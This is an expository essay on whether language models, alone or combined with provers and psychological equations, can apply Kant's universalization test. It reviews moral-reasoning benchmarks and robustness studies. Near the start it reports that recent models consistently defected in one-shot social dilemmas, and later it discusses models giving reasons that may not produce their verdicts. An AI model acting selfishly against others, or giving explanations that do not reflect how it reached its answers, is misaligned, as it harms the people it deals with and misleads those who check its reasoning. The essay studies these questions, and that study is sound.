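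In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Prudence therefore gives neither player a reason to cooperate, although the question "what if everyone did that?" clearly favours cooperation. *Benchmarking Cooperation-Sustaining Mechanisms and LLM Agents in Social Dilemmas* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues) found that recent models consistently defected in one-shot dilemmas, with or without reasoning enabled. Those models may well be able to explain what is wrong with universal defection. A system that only gives advice needs this ability, but a system that acts would also have to follow its own advice.

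One could instead instruct the agents to reason in a Kantian way. *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 workshop paper by Samoylenko at the machine learning conference ICML, describes a game in which several agents share limited computing resources. Samoylenko told some agents to maximize their own payoff and told the Kantian agents to consider what would happen if the relevant others followed the same rule, then tested whether adding Kantian agents improved strategies and payoffs. Samoylenko concludes that language models can reproduce Kantian reasoning "with several qualifications". The results depended on how the prompt specified the Kantian agent, and weaker models sometimes appeared more effective than stronger ones.

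A Kantian equilibrium is an idea from economics. In a game where everyone has the same options and payoffs, its simplest form is the action that gives each player the most if everybody takes it. For GovSim's full lake, that action is catching 10 tons each. This requirement is stricter than Kant's because only the law with the highest payoff meets it. Catching 8 tons each would also preserve the lake and earn everyone an income, so that maxim passes the practical contradiction test even though it isn't the equilibrium.

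Payoffs are also a poor measure of whether an agent has universalized correctly. Suppose one agent in GovSim takes 10 tons and the other four take 20 each. The lake drops to 10 tons before the fish reproduce, and the restrained agent earns half as much as the others, even though it chose the right amount for a world where everyone acts alike.

When a game has fixed rules, a learning algorithm can find a Kantian equilibrium without a language model. *Kant-Q* (2026) describes one that chooses a single action for all agents, so it compares only outcomes in which everyone does the same thing. In a version of GovSim's fishery with eight possible catches, it preserved the lake for twelve months and caught the full 120 tons per agent. The algorithm universalizes by construction, but someone must first specify the actions, the rewards and how the fish population grows.

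### Whether a model remembers the answer

Suppose a model rejects Kant's lying promise and explains that lenders would stop believing borrowers. Books and lecture notes have repeated this verdict and explanation for generations, so the model can produce both from memory. Its correct answer is therefore weak evidence of how it would judge a maxim that nobody has written about.

In *Beyond Verdicts* (AAAI 2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 66 used fixed sets of cases, and they warn that newer models may have seen such cases in training.

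*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests applied to language models, adds indirect evidence from the Defining Issues Test, which measures how far people appeal to general principles when thinking about moral dilemmas. Models' scores fell substantially when researchers changed the language or the prompt. The review describes this drop as consistent with models matching the form of a good answer rather than reasoning from principles. The scores may also have fallen because the models understood some of the languages less well, so the result is inconclusive even for that test.

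MoralExceptQA shows a related problem in an old model. Among scenarios about cutting in line for a bathroom, InstructGPT gave more similar verdicts to scenarios with more similar wording (correlation 0.90). The correlation across all scenarios was only 0.19, so the pattern was not general. But one word can reverse the verdict in a universalization test, and a model that relies on similar wording would miss the change.

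A search of arXiv in October 2026 found no study that gives current models unfamiliar maxims and measures how well they apply Kant's test. It was a limited search and could have missed one. Such a study would be fairly easy to design, because whoever writes the cases can fix the facts. Here are two constructed examples:

- **The ribbons:** A hiker ties orange ribbons to trees in order to find her own way back. If every hiker in the forest does this, there are orange ribbons along every path, and hers no longer show her the way. The maxim fails the practical contradiction test, although it sounds innocent and does little harm.
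- **The fund:** A town fund lends money to anyone who signs a promise to repay. Its rules forbid the clerks to consider whether they believe the promise, and a large bequest covers all losses. A man signs in order to get money, knowing that he will not repay. If everyone who needs money does the same, he still gets his loan, so the maxim passes.

The fund is especially useful because it closely resembles Kant's example. A model that answers "nobody would believe such promises" has probably recalled the textbook, since the fund's decisions don't depend on belief. A model might also reject the false signature as dishonest. Many people would agree, but that judgment doesn't come from applying the test specified in the prompt.

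Cases like these also avoid an objection that Snoswell and colleagues raise against most moral evaluations. Three quarters of the papers in their survey compared the models' judgments with a reference answer, although reasonable people disagree about many moral questions. Reasonable people can disagree about whether the man's act is wrong, but not about whether it would still bring him money under the stated rules.

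Constructed cases would still be weak evidence of how well a model handles an ordinary message such as the student's. Snoswell and colleagues found that nearly all existing evaluations present scenarios in which somebody has already picked out the morally relevant features. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. This also weakens the claim that a model working alone can handle any situation. It will return an answer for any description, but these evaluations hardly test whether it picks out the morally relevant features of a long, untidy one.

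### Whether the stated reasons produce the verdict

A model may write out a correct application of the test but reach its verdict in some other way. It might react unfavourably to the student's lie, then write a paragraph about lost trust because it was prompted to. The paragraph would be true and would support the verdict, but the model would have given the same verdict without it.

Moral evaluations have paid little attention to whether models' verdicts rest on the justifications they give. Of the 69 papers surveyed by Snoswell and colleagues, 33 asked models to justify their verdicts and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, but none investigated whether the verdicts depended on it. Snoswell and colleagues call for moral evaluations to draw on research into chain-of-thought faithfulness, which studies whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers.

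An explanation that matches the model's verdict doesn't show that the model considered the particular case. When Jin and colleagues had InstructGPT explain its answers to the direct question, every explanation matched the verdict, but 79% cited the rule without mentioning the new circumstances of the case.

The results for the separate questions are also puzzling. InstructGPT scored 36.6 on questions about a rule's purpose, below the 41.5 for random guessing, but MoralCoT, which includes this question, improved the final verdicts. The improvement may come from the answers about gains and losses, which were better than chance. Still, a reader who saw a good verdict below a statement about the rule's purpose could easily give that statement too much credit.

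One way to test whether a model's verdict depends on its written reasoning is to change the reasoning and see whether the verdict changes. Suppose a model writes that instructors would stop believing claims of illness if every student who needed more time made them, and concludes that the lie would fail as a general practice. The experimenter replaces the sentence about instructors with one stating that they would go on believing the claims, and has the model continue from there. If the verdict stays the same and the model gives no new reason, the original sentence probably did not matter. If the verdict changes, it depended on the sentence, at least in that run.

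The experimenter could also test whether the model applies the same reason in other cases. Snoswell and colleagues argue that a justification is valuable only if it expresses considerations that would be equally binding in similar cases. If a model rejects the student's lie because instructors would stop believing students, it should also reject a patient's lie about severe pain to get an earlier appointment, provided receptionists would likewise stop believing patients. It should drop that objection when an appointment depends only on a blood test.

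Singh's proof about lying also doesn't use the premise about trust that should explain its verdict, but its printed steps list the premises it does use, so a reader can find the gap. A language model's paragraph about trust doesn't show what the verdict depended on, so the experimenter has to work this out by changing one sentence or fact at a time.

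## Numerical models of what happens if everyone acts

The language model supplies a few numbers, and an equation combines them into a verdict. A reader can see what the verdict depended on, change one number and repeat the calculation. Numbers also suit the question of how many false claims an instructor will tolerate, which the formal logics handled badly. But psychologists wrote the equation tested so far to describe how people judge, not to apply Kant's test.

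### Interested parties and the harm threshold

Many people think it is wrong not to vote, although a single missing vote almost never changes anything. Asked why, they tend to reply, "Imagine if everybody did that!" Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, set out to discover whether people really judge actions this way. (This is the psychological work behind the statement that the GovSim experimenters added to their agents' memories.)

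Taken literally, the question "What if everyone did that?" gives absurd results. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but it isn't wrong to become one. Levine and colleagues therefore propose that people imagine everyone *feeling free* to act. People already feel free to become dentists, and few want to. The answer then depends on the number of interested parties, meaning those who would do the act if they felt free to.

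The model has two inputs. One is the number of interested parties, nᵢ. The other is a utility function, U(n), which gives the total well-being of the people affected when n people act. The probability that someone judges the act acceptable is

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β))

The formula compares a world in which nobody acts, U(0), with one in which all the interested parties do, U(nᵢ). The number τ sets how strongly the difference between them affects the judgment, and β sets which way people lean when the two worlds are about equally good.

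In a constructed example, a new fishing method brings in more fish, but the stock collapses once more than 7 people use it. Total utility is U(0) = 0 with no users, 5 with 3 users, and −40 with 15 users. τ is 0.1 and β is −1, so that people lean towards acceptance.

- **3 interested people:** the exponent is 0.1 × (0 − 5) − 1 = −1.5, and the probability of acceptance is 82%.
- **15 interested people:** the exponent is 0.1 × (0 + 40) − 1 = 3, and the probability of acceptance is 5%.

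The second result applies even if only one of the 15 will actually use the method and the fish are in no danger.

The same lake could also give both results, depending on the principle. Suppose 15 people want to use the method and 3 of them are over seventy. If the principle is "anyone may use it", the number in the formula is 15. If it is "anyone over seventy may use it", the number is 3, and the act becomes acceptable. The same tailoring let the carer's lie pass. Levine and colleagues leave open how people choose the principle, asking why it shouldn't be "Everybody named John may use the hook".

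### Testing the model on people

Most of the experiments are about John, who is on holiday at a lake with 19 other people. A powerful new hook goes on sale. The fish stock is unaffected if fewer than three people use the hook, but is certain to collapse if more than seven do. John knows that nobody else will use it. In one version, the others don't want it. In the other, they would all like to use it but have decided against it because they worry about the fish.

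When nobody else was interested in using the hook, 76% of participants accepted John's use of it, but only 44% did when everyone was interested. People who judged only by what will actually happen would give both versions the same answer, since one hook does no damage.

A follow-up tested another possible explanation for this result, that participants had taken the others' refusal as a sign of a social norm against the hook. This time the others always refused out of a commitment to traditional fishing, and the researchers varied only whether heavy use could destroy the stock. John's action was acceptable to 51% of participants when it could and 93% when it couldn't. A norm against the hook would not explain this difference, because the refusals were identical.

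Levine and colleagues then gave each participant six versions with different numbers of interested people. Acceptance fell most sharply where the number passed the point of harm, and the drop moved when the researchers changed how many hooks the lake could bear. But only 27% of participants changed their answers, while 55% always accepted John's action and 18% never did. The researchers fitted τ and β to the 27%, roughly 95 people, after excluding half of the original 700 for failing control questions. The formula describes these people well, with the same τ and β for both lakes, but it doesn't describe how most participants judged.

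The fishing stories describe what Levine and colleagues call a threshold problem, in which an act is harmless if a few people do it but harmful if many do. They chose this structure because other theories have trouble explaining why one person's harmless act would be wrong. Each armed robbery does harm by itself, so nobody needs to imagine everyone joining in to see why it is wrong.

### The tour boat

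If everyone at the lake uses the new hook, the fish disappear and John can no longer catch any. This outcome both harms the group and defeats John's purpose, so the fishing story can't show which of the two matters to people. Levine and colleagues separated them with another story, in which John runs a tour boat and a new motor oil would increase his profits. The fishermen would profit from the oil too. If many of them use it, the fish die, but John's tours would still make money.

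A separate group of participants rated what would happen in each story. The table gives the share who expected no loss.

| Expected result | Fishing, only John acts | Fishing, everyone acts | Tour boat, only John acts | Tour boat, everyone acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fishermen are no worse off | 80% | 30% | 87% | 14% |
| John is no worse off | 94% | 48% | 96% | 88% |
| John is no less likely to achieve his goal | 97% | 62% | 96% | 90% |

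In the tour boat scenario, 90% of participants thought that John would be at least as likely to achieve his goal if everyone used the oil. His maxim therefore passes the practical contradiction test, as does that of the boat owner who dumps rubbish at sea. But only 42% of the participants who read that all the fishermen were interested in the oil accepted its use, compared with 71% of a different group who read that none were. The harm to the fishermen seems to explain the difference.

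This is the clearest evidence that "universalization" in this research means harm-based universalization. A program that correctly applied the practical contradiction test would accept John's use of the oil no matter how many fishermen were interested. If it were scored against these participants' judgments, it would appear to ignore the most important fact in the story.

### Three ways to divide the work

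Levine's formula needs numbers, and somebody has to get them out of a story. Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, gave this job to the March 2023 version of GPT-4. They first tried three designs on MoralExceptQA, the dataset about when people allow exceptions to rules:

- **GPT-4 chooses the features.** It reads all the scenarios about one rule and lists what matters, such as whether anyone is threatening Hank's son. It then gives each scenario a value for each feature, for example 1 for a threat and 0 for none. A linear regression, which finds the weights that best fit a set of data, turns these values into a predicted human judgment.
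- **Researchers choose the features.** They take them from psychological studies, GPT-4 fills in the values, and a regression again finds the weights.
- **Researchers also supply the equation.** GPT-4 fills in the values, and an existing psychological model computes the judgment.

In the property cases, for instance, GPT-4 estimates the cost of undoing the damage, and the equation weighs it against the money the stranger is offering. The model for the queue cases comes from *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022), which asked participants how long someone would delay the line, who would gain or lose, and what would happen if such line-cutting were always allowed. The cannonball cases had no psychological model, so the third design used a regression there too.

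In the table, the average error is the gap between the predicted and actual share of people who accept an act, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | F1 score | Accuracy | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 83.18 | 84.29% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 with MoralCoT's questions | 67.01 | 72.13% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 chooses features, regression | 83.58 | 83.33% | 0.10 |
| Researchers choose features, regression | 84.34 | 84.13% | 0.10 |
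| Researchers choose features and equation | 84.34 | 84.13% | 0.11 |
| Psychological models with human values | 88.27 | 88.10% | 0.08 |

MoralCoT's questions had helped the older InstructGPT, but they lowered GPT-4's score by 16 points. A fixed series of questions can evidently make a stronger model perform worse.

The best hybrids beat GPT-4 alone by 1.2 points on F1 and did very slightly worse on accuracy. GPT-4's F1 score varied by about four points across four wordings of the prompt, so this is no real difference. *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, an earlier workshop paper by Kwon, Levine and Tenenbaum (2023), reported a gain of 20 points over the previous best score. GPT-4 alone scores almost 19 points higher than InstructGPT with MoralCoT, so nearly all of a gain that size comes from replacing InstructGPT with GPT-4.

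The hybrids have a much clearer advantage in average error, but part of it probably comes from fitting their regressions to the same human judgments that the hybrids had to predict. Plain GPT-4 was not fitted to those judgments. The main text of the 2024 paper does not mention holding back any scenarios for testing. This matters especially for the 28 cannonball cases, because a regression with several features can match so few cases partly by chance. The psychological models had a similar advantage, since they came from the research that produced the scenarios.

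The hybrids' accuracy scores correspond to 105 and 106 right answers out of 126, and no whole number of right answers on the dataset's 148 scenarios would produce them. The researchers may therefore have scored the hybrids on only some of the scenarios, which would make small differences even harder to interpret.

The psychological models with values supplied by people scored best, so better estimates of the features could still improve the hybrids, at least at predicting what people find acceptable.

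### GPT-4 and the fishing hook

In their second experiment, Kwon and colleagues applied the third design to Levine's fishing stories. GPT-4 estimated how much better or worse things would go if a given number of people used the new hook, and the universalization formula turned its estimates into a predicted judgment. For comparison, the researchers applied the same formula to people's estimates and asked GPT-4 directly for a moral judgment.

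| Method | Average error | Accuracy | Correlation with human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with human estimates | 0.06 | 100% | 0.96 |
| Formula with GPT-4's estimates | 0.13 | 100% | 0.92 |
| GPT-4 alone | 0.44 | 50% | 0.66 |

Here the hybrid is far better than GPT-4 alone. Kwon and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 alone was completely unresponsive to the morally relevant features, but a correlation of 0.66 suggests that it responded to them somewhat. It may have been so biased towards one answer that it got half the cases wrong.

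The perfect accuracy is less impressive because all the cases are versions of one story, with different numbers of interested people and two harm thresholds. Levine's study had only twelve such combinations, and Levine and colleagues had already fitted the formula to judgments about them. The main text also does not specify whose judgments the hybrid had to predict. This matters because 55% of participants in Levine's study accepted John's action whatever the numbers, so a program that always answered "acceptable" would have agreed with the majority nearly every time. The correct answers varied across the cases, which suggests that the hybrid had to predict the judgments of the minority whose answers depended on the numbers.

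GPT-4's estimates closely followed the experimenters' intended values, staying level until the number of users reached the harm threshold and then dropping. People's estimates began to fall as the number of users approached the threshold. This difference made GPT-4's estimates worse than people's for predicting moral judgments, because the formula described people who start to worry before the threshold, and Kwon and colleagues ask whether GPT-4 is "too accurate".

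GPT-4's estimates would be the better ones for an actual universalization test if the threshold is exactly where the story puts it. With a real lake, the people might be right to worry early, since nobody knows precisely how many hooks the fish can survive.

The stories state the threshold at which the fish stock collapses, so GPT-4 didn't need any other information about fish. Ordinary descriptions rarely include such a number, but a program can calculate it by simulation if the world is simple enough. In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) built a virtual environment in which agents queue for water and some leave the line to get it sooner. Another version of the study, *When it's not out of line to get out of line*, explains that the researchers tested whether leaving the line could be universalized by simulating every agent heading straight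 for the water. A programmer has to build such a world first, including its walls, wells and rules of movement, and nobody has a comparable simulation of a university department.

### Inputs that a reader can check

If the hybrid rejects John's hook because GPT-4 estimated that five users would ruin the lake, a reader can find that estimate, check it against the story, correct it and recalculate the result.

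This only works for facts that the formula includes. If John had promised his daughter that he wouldn't use the hook, neither nᵢ nor U(n) would reflect the promise unless someone counted her disappointment as a loss of utility. A reader who checked both numbers would find them correct despite the omission. The researchers could leave out such facts because they wrote the stories themselves and knew which two facts mattered.

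GPT-4 could do some of this work. When it chose the features for the MoralExceptQA scenarios, many of its choices overlapped with the psychologists', and the hybrid scored almost as well. But GPT-4 chose the features after reading every scenario about a rule, and the regression needed human judgments to weight them. A single message from a student would come without a set of related scenarios or human judgments about them.

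Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists have no model for most moral situations, and that a system would also need a way to choose the right model for each case. To address this choice, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, treat universalization as one of several shortcuts for working out what the people affected would agree to. Others are following an existing rule and simulating a negotiation. An AI system would choose the method with the greatest expected benefit to everyone, after deducting for the computing and information it requires. For universalization, they suggest that a language model could translate a situation into symbols and an algorithm could compute the result, which would extend the fishing hybrid to other cases.

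They haven't yet tested that design. Their experiment compared four prompts on four newer models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1. One prompt asked for a judgment with no guidance. The others told the model to follow rules, simulate a negotiation, or choose between those two methods. None asked it to universalize. The test had 240 cases, such as whether an AI agent may open a protected file when its owner can't be reached. With the negotiation prompt, the models got nearly all of them right. But the researchers had defined the right answer as the one that benefits everyone, and the negotiation prompt told the models to look for exactly that. The result shows that these models can follow such an instruction, but not how well they could estimate what happens when everyone acts.

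### Predicting people and applying Kant's test

Awad and colleagues describe their work on queues as descriptive ethics, which studies what people *think* is right rather than what is right. The fishing hybrid is also descriptive. It predicts the probability that people will accept an act, so a correct prediction may reproduce their mistakes. If people became more relaxed about overfishing, the researchers would have to refit τ and β, and the model would then predict higher acceptance of using the same hook in the same lake.

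Levine's imagined world also differs from Kant's because the formula counts only people who would act if they felt free to, whereas in Kant's universalized world everyone with the same purpose acts on the maxim. The maxim of becoming a dentist to earn a living causes no trouble in Levine's version, because few people want to be dentists. Under Kant's law, everyone who needs a living becomes a dentist, almost none of them can find enough patients, and the maxim appears to fail. Levine's version gives the more sensible answer here, but it tests something different from Kant's law.

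A calculation could still help with the practical contradiction test. It would compare the agent's chance of achieving the purpose now with the chance in the universalized world, rather than measure total well-being. Levine and colleagues already collected ratings of this kind when they asked whether John would still achieve his goal.

A language model might estimate that instructors now grant 95% of requests based on illness, but would grant only 10% if all 80 students who are short of time claimed to be ill. The student's general lie would then almost always fail in the universalized world. If only the 4 carers lied, the estimate might be 90%, and their maxim would pass. Trust can decline gradually under these estimates, whereas Olson's premise is that one false promise destroys all belief.

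Someone would then have to decide how far the chance must fall before it counts as a contradiction. If instructors still granted 60% of requests, the lie would work more often than not, but much less often than it does now. Kant's test is whether the act would still achieve its purpose, and it includes no percentage. The department's records might confirm the 95% figure but not the 10%, because the department has never had a term in which every student short of time claimed to be ill.

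## Whether the combination removes the hard judgments or moves them

Setting that threshold is one of the decisions needed to get from an ordinary message to a verdict. The table lists seven others, with who or what makes each one in each design and what could check the result. "Model" means a language model.

| Decision | Person writes, prover decides | Model writes, prover decides | Model estimates, equation decides | Model alone | Possible check |
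|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the act | Person | Model | Model | Model | The agent, or a reader who knows the case |
| Purpose | Person | Model | Model (Levine's formula leaves it out) | Model | The agent's answers to specific questions |
| Relevant circumstances | Person (FULL leaves them out) | Model, if the logic has a place for them | The author of the equation, who fixes its inputs | Model | Deleting each one shows whether it changes the verdict, but not whether it belongs |
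| Who counts as "everyone" | The logic's rules, applied to a person's wording | The logic's rules, applied to the model's wording | The story or the model, as a number | Model | A reader who compares the law with the English |
| Social consequences | Person, as premises | Model, as premises | Model, as estimates | Model, often without stating them | Evidence about how people behave |
| Meaning of the formulas | Person | Model | The author of the equation | No formulas | A person who reads a translation back into English |
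| Deduction | Prover | Prover | Calculation | Model | The prover checks each step, and anyone can repeat a calculation |

The prover guarantees only that the deduction is valid. Whether the hybrid is an improvement depends on the comparison. Unlike the existing provers, it can accept ordinary messages, but a language model now makes the decisions that a philosopher used to make carefully. Compared with a language model working alone, it adds a checked deduction and a written list of premises, though the same model still makes the other decisions.

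Who counts as "everyone" depends on how the maxim is worded, even though FULL computes the universal law mechanically by substituting variables for names. Olson offers this substitution as a "working solution" to a problem that Herman and O'Neill had found hard. Suppose the language model writes Karli's purpose as having travel money. Under the universal law, everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to someone. If the model instead writes the purpose as having *Jan's* money, FULL replaces Jan's name in the purpose with a variable too, and the law becomes that everyone who wants a particular person's money makes a false promise to that person. Both descriptions fit the story, so the model's wording determines which law FULL tests.

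### How errors combine

Suppose a language model gets each of four steps right 90% of the time: the act and its purpose, the circumstances, the facts about society, and the translation into logic. If the errors are independent, the model gets all four right in about 66% of runs (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656). The prover then performs a fifth step without errors, which leaves the figure at 66%. To reach 90%, the model would need about 97.4% accuracy at each of the four steps. These figures are illustrative because the real error rates are unknown.

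The errors are unlikely to be independent when one language model performs every step. If it misreads the student's message as a true report of illness, it will describe the act wrongly, leave out the failed childcare and supply facts about honest claims of illness. With 90% accuracy at each step, the share of fully correct runs could range from 60%, if no run contains two errors, to 90%, if the errors always occur together.

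Correlated errors can leave more runs fully correct, since the errors cluster in fewer runs. But they also make the faulty runs harder to detect, because a maxim, a set of facts and a translation that share one misreading are consistent with each other. The same model may repeat the misreading if asked again. Asking a different model helps only if it tends to misread different messages.

A run that contains an error can still reach the right verdict, since there are usually only two possible verdicts. In the example, a third of the system's runs contain an error. If half of those reach the right verdict by luck, the system gives the right verdict about 83% of the time.

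Two errors can cancel out. Suppose a model describes the student's lie as a plain request for more time, then adds the false premise that asking works only if somebody who wants an extension does not ask. FULL then prohibits the maxim. That is probably the right verdict on the general lie, but nothing in the derivation refers to a lie. A test that scores only verdicts would count this run as a success.

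### The authority of a proof

A sceptic can argue that the hybrid only moves the hard judgments and makes the result look more certain than it is. Mathematicians usually agree on the axioms before anyone proves a theorem, but in a hybrid, a language model writes new premises for each case after reading it. A repair loop may also push the model towards premises that support a verdict it has already reached. Users who see a proof attached to the verdict may trust it because they know Isabelle is reliable in mathematics, although Isabelle cannot check whether the premises about instructors or lenders are true.

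The word "uncontroversial" makes this problem worse. Singh applies it to the convention of trust, and remarks that most philosophers don't bother to justify this assumption. Skipping the justification may be reasonable for one premise that many people have read, but it would be much less reasonable for the thousands that a language model might write in a day.

This argument is weakest where it claims that the hybrid only relocates judgment. Language models also make mistakes in deduction, and a solver can remove those. In *DeonticBench*, for example, o3 calculated far more baggage fees correctly when it wrote a program than when it answered directly. The gain is probably smaller for Kant's test, because the deductions are short. The proof about Karli's false promise takes only seven lines, while calculating a baggage fee can involve many interacting rules.

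A better display would also reduce the false authority. The system could report that the student's lie defeats its purpose if 80 students would make the same claim and if instructors stop trusting such claims once most are false. Users could then dispute either condition. Some will skip the conditions and read only the verdict, so designers should test the display. They could show two groups the same argument with a false premise, label it "formally verified" for one group only, and count how many people in each group notice the error.

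### Explicit premises and like cases

Others may accept that the hybrid moves the hard judgments and still count this as progress. Singh points out that a system built from a stated ethical theory lets people argue for or against its conclusions. Explicit premises also let different people check different parts of the argument, so nobody has to be an expert on all of it. An instructor knows how instructors react to excuses, a logician can read the formulas, and the student can answer questions about her purpose.

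A derivation can also contain more information than a verdict. In FULL, Olson can tell the kind of duty from the form of the contradiction. A contradiction about the maxim's own purpose produces a strict duty, while one about something every will requires, such as being alive, produces a looser duty.

Errors also become easier to locate. Kwon and colleagues' predictions improved when people, rather than GPT-4, supplied the values, which suggests that GPT-4's estimates caused some of the errors. Researchers have no such input to replace when a language model writes only a verdict and a paragraph of reasons.

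But a list of premises doesn't show what it leaves out, such as John's promise to his daughter not to use the fishing hook. To notice the omission, someone has to know the situation or think to ask about it, and that takes the same judgment the explicit list was supposed to make easier.

The claim that like cases will get like verdicts is weaker still. A prover gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same formulas. But if two students describe the same lie in different words, the language model may extract different maxims, and the prover may then give different verdicts. The hybrid is consistent only if its language model translates equivalent descriptions into equivalent formulas.

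### How much rewording changes moral verdicts

The studies below measure whether rewording a story changes a language model's moral verdict. They are the closest available evidence on whether rewording changes the extracted maxim, which they don't measure.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined an experiment based on the Moral Machine, a project that asked people whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In the original experiment, Takemoto gave language models two outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", and concluded that their preferences largely matched people's. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still cites this conclusion for the claim that larger models align closely with people's combined preferences.

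Oh and Demberg found that the scenarios were unbalanced. When the outcomes differed in the number of people saved, "Case 1" saved the larger group about three quarters of the time. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore appear to favor saving more lives. They generated 50,000 balanced scenarios and gave them to four open models in 16 formats, eight with the "Case" labels and eight with "(A)" and "(B)". Within each set, they swapped the labels or the order of the outcomes, changed the punctuation between sections, or made small changes to the instructions, without changing who would live or die.

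The table shows how often models chose a different outcome than in the original format, and how often they made the same choice in all 16 formats.

| Model | Changed when the labels became (A) and (B) | Changed when the order was swapped | Same choice in all 16 formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53.2% | 51.7% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 38.3% | 78.2% | 0.01% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.4% | 43.1% | 1.3% |
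| Llama-3.1-70B | 19.8% | 19.3% | 12.6% |

As a control, Oh and Demberg used scenarios with an obvious answer, where one option killed people and the other spared them. The largest model chose correctly 99% of the time with the "Case" labels and 94% with the letters, so it understood the task. But it answered consistently across all 16 formats in only 65% of these easy scenarios. That standard is evidently very strict, which makes the 12.6% a little less damning.

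The largest model's results also illustrate correlated errors. If each change of format had affected its choices independently, the model would have made the same choice in all 16 formats in only about 2% of scenarios. The actual figure is about five times higher, so the changes must have been concentrated in certain scenarios.

These models are old and mostly small. Results for newer models are mixed. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning on and off. In both modes, every model gave the same verdict on both wordings of a scenario in at least nine of the ten pairs. This is a much better result, but ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and Madur wrote the scenarios without having independent ethicists validate them.

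Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found much less stability in five models, including GPT-5.2. They had each model compare pairs of wrongs, such as disloyalty and physical harm, and used its answers to rank seven kinds of moral violation. In 26 of 30 sets of comparisons, reversing the order within each pair changed the ranking or, where there was no ranking, the pattern of inconsistencies. GPT-5.2 was the most stable and kept the same result in three of its six sets. This is another strict measure, since a ranking counts as changed even if only two adjacent violations swap places, but some changes were large. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm fell from the worst violation to the second least serious. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, so they might do better if allowed to reason.

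Averaging hid this instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all its sets, the rankings for four of the five models were neat and nearly identical. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set. A hybrid that averages many runs could also look consistent even if the individual runs disagree about the maxim.

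*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) is the most useful study for ordinary messages. It uses 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A separate language model reworded the posts, and two people checked a sample of 100 and both judged that every rewording preserved the core moral conflict. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two other models then chose among five verdicts about who was at fault.

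| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (the same post judged again) | 4–13%, depending on the model |
| Small edits, such as a different trivial detail | 7.5% |
| A different narrative point of view or style | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |

Small edits to a post changed verdicts no more often than judging the same post twice did. Switching the point of view changed them much more often, and so did asking for the explanation before the verdict, even though that leaves the story unchanged. Reasoning models also changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the format of the task changed. The changes were concentrated in ambiguous cases. Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that only the other person was at fault.

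Translation is another kind of rewording. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) translated three sets of moral questions, including MoralExceptQA, and had 13 open models judge them in six languages. The verdicts differed substantially between languages, although a separate check found that the translations largely preserved the meaning. A hybrid might therefore give two students different verdicts on the same lie because one wrote in English and the other in Hindi.

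A hybrid might handle changes in narrative perspective better than a model that gives verdicts directly. Every extracted maxim has the same form, so a story told in the first person and the same story told in the third person could produce the same formula. Alternatively, the change of perspective could alter the purpose the model extracts, and the prover would then return opposite verdicts. The existing studies don't show which is more common.

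### Judgment before the test

A Kantian could object that this debate rests on a misunderstanding, because judgment always came before the test and nobody meant the test to replace it. Kant argues in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that rules cannot replace judgment. To apply a rule, a person must recognize that a case falls under it. Any further rule for recognizing such cases would also have to be applied, so at some point the person must judge without one. Herman and O'Neill disagree about what guides this judgment, but both think an agent must describe the act adequately before testing a maxim.

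On this view, the test has the narrower purpose of catching people who make exceptions for themselves. The student wants instructors to trust students who say they are ill, but she also wants to use that trust when she isn't ill. Kant's test exposes this conflict once she honestly states what she is doing. The test can't make her honest, but that is no more a defect than arithmetic's inability to stop someone from entering false figures in the accounts.

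The Kantian can also object that the language model in a hybrid has to infer the student's maxim from a short message. In Kant's procedure, the student tests her own maxim, and she usually knows more than anyone else about why she lied. A tool that asked her questions and let her word the maxim would be closer to that procedure than one that extracted the maxim automatically.

This is a good reply to anyone who faults the formula for needing judgment, but a much weaker argument against using a language model. The regress shows that rules alone aren't enough for judgment, but a language model doesn't choose maxims from a written list of rules. It has learned from an enormous number of examples, as people have in a different way. The regress doesn't show whether the model has learned to judge well, which has to be tested by experiment.

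A defender can also use the Kantian view to protect the test from any counterexample. If a lie passes because its maxim is very narrow, the defender can reply that the agent described the lie badly. The reply may be right, but it needs a reason other than the unwelcome verdict. Otherwise the defender is using the verdict to choose the maxim, as a biased repair loop does. A fair assessment of the test needs a way to recognize a well-formulated maxim before anyone knows the result.

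### Experiments that would separate these views

Researchers could run the following experiments on one collection of cases. Some cases, like the hiker's ribbons and the town fund, would be written so that the stated facts determine the right answer under the practical contradiction test. Others would be ordinary messages like the student's. The system should judge each case several times unchanged, because the other results are hard to interpret until we know how often its verdict on the same case varies.

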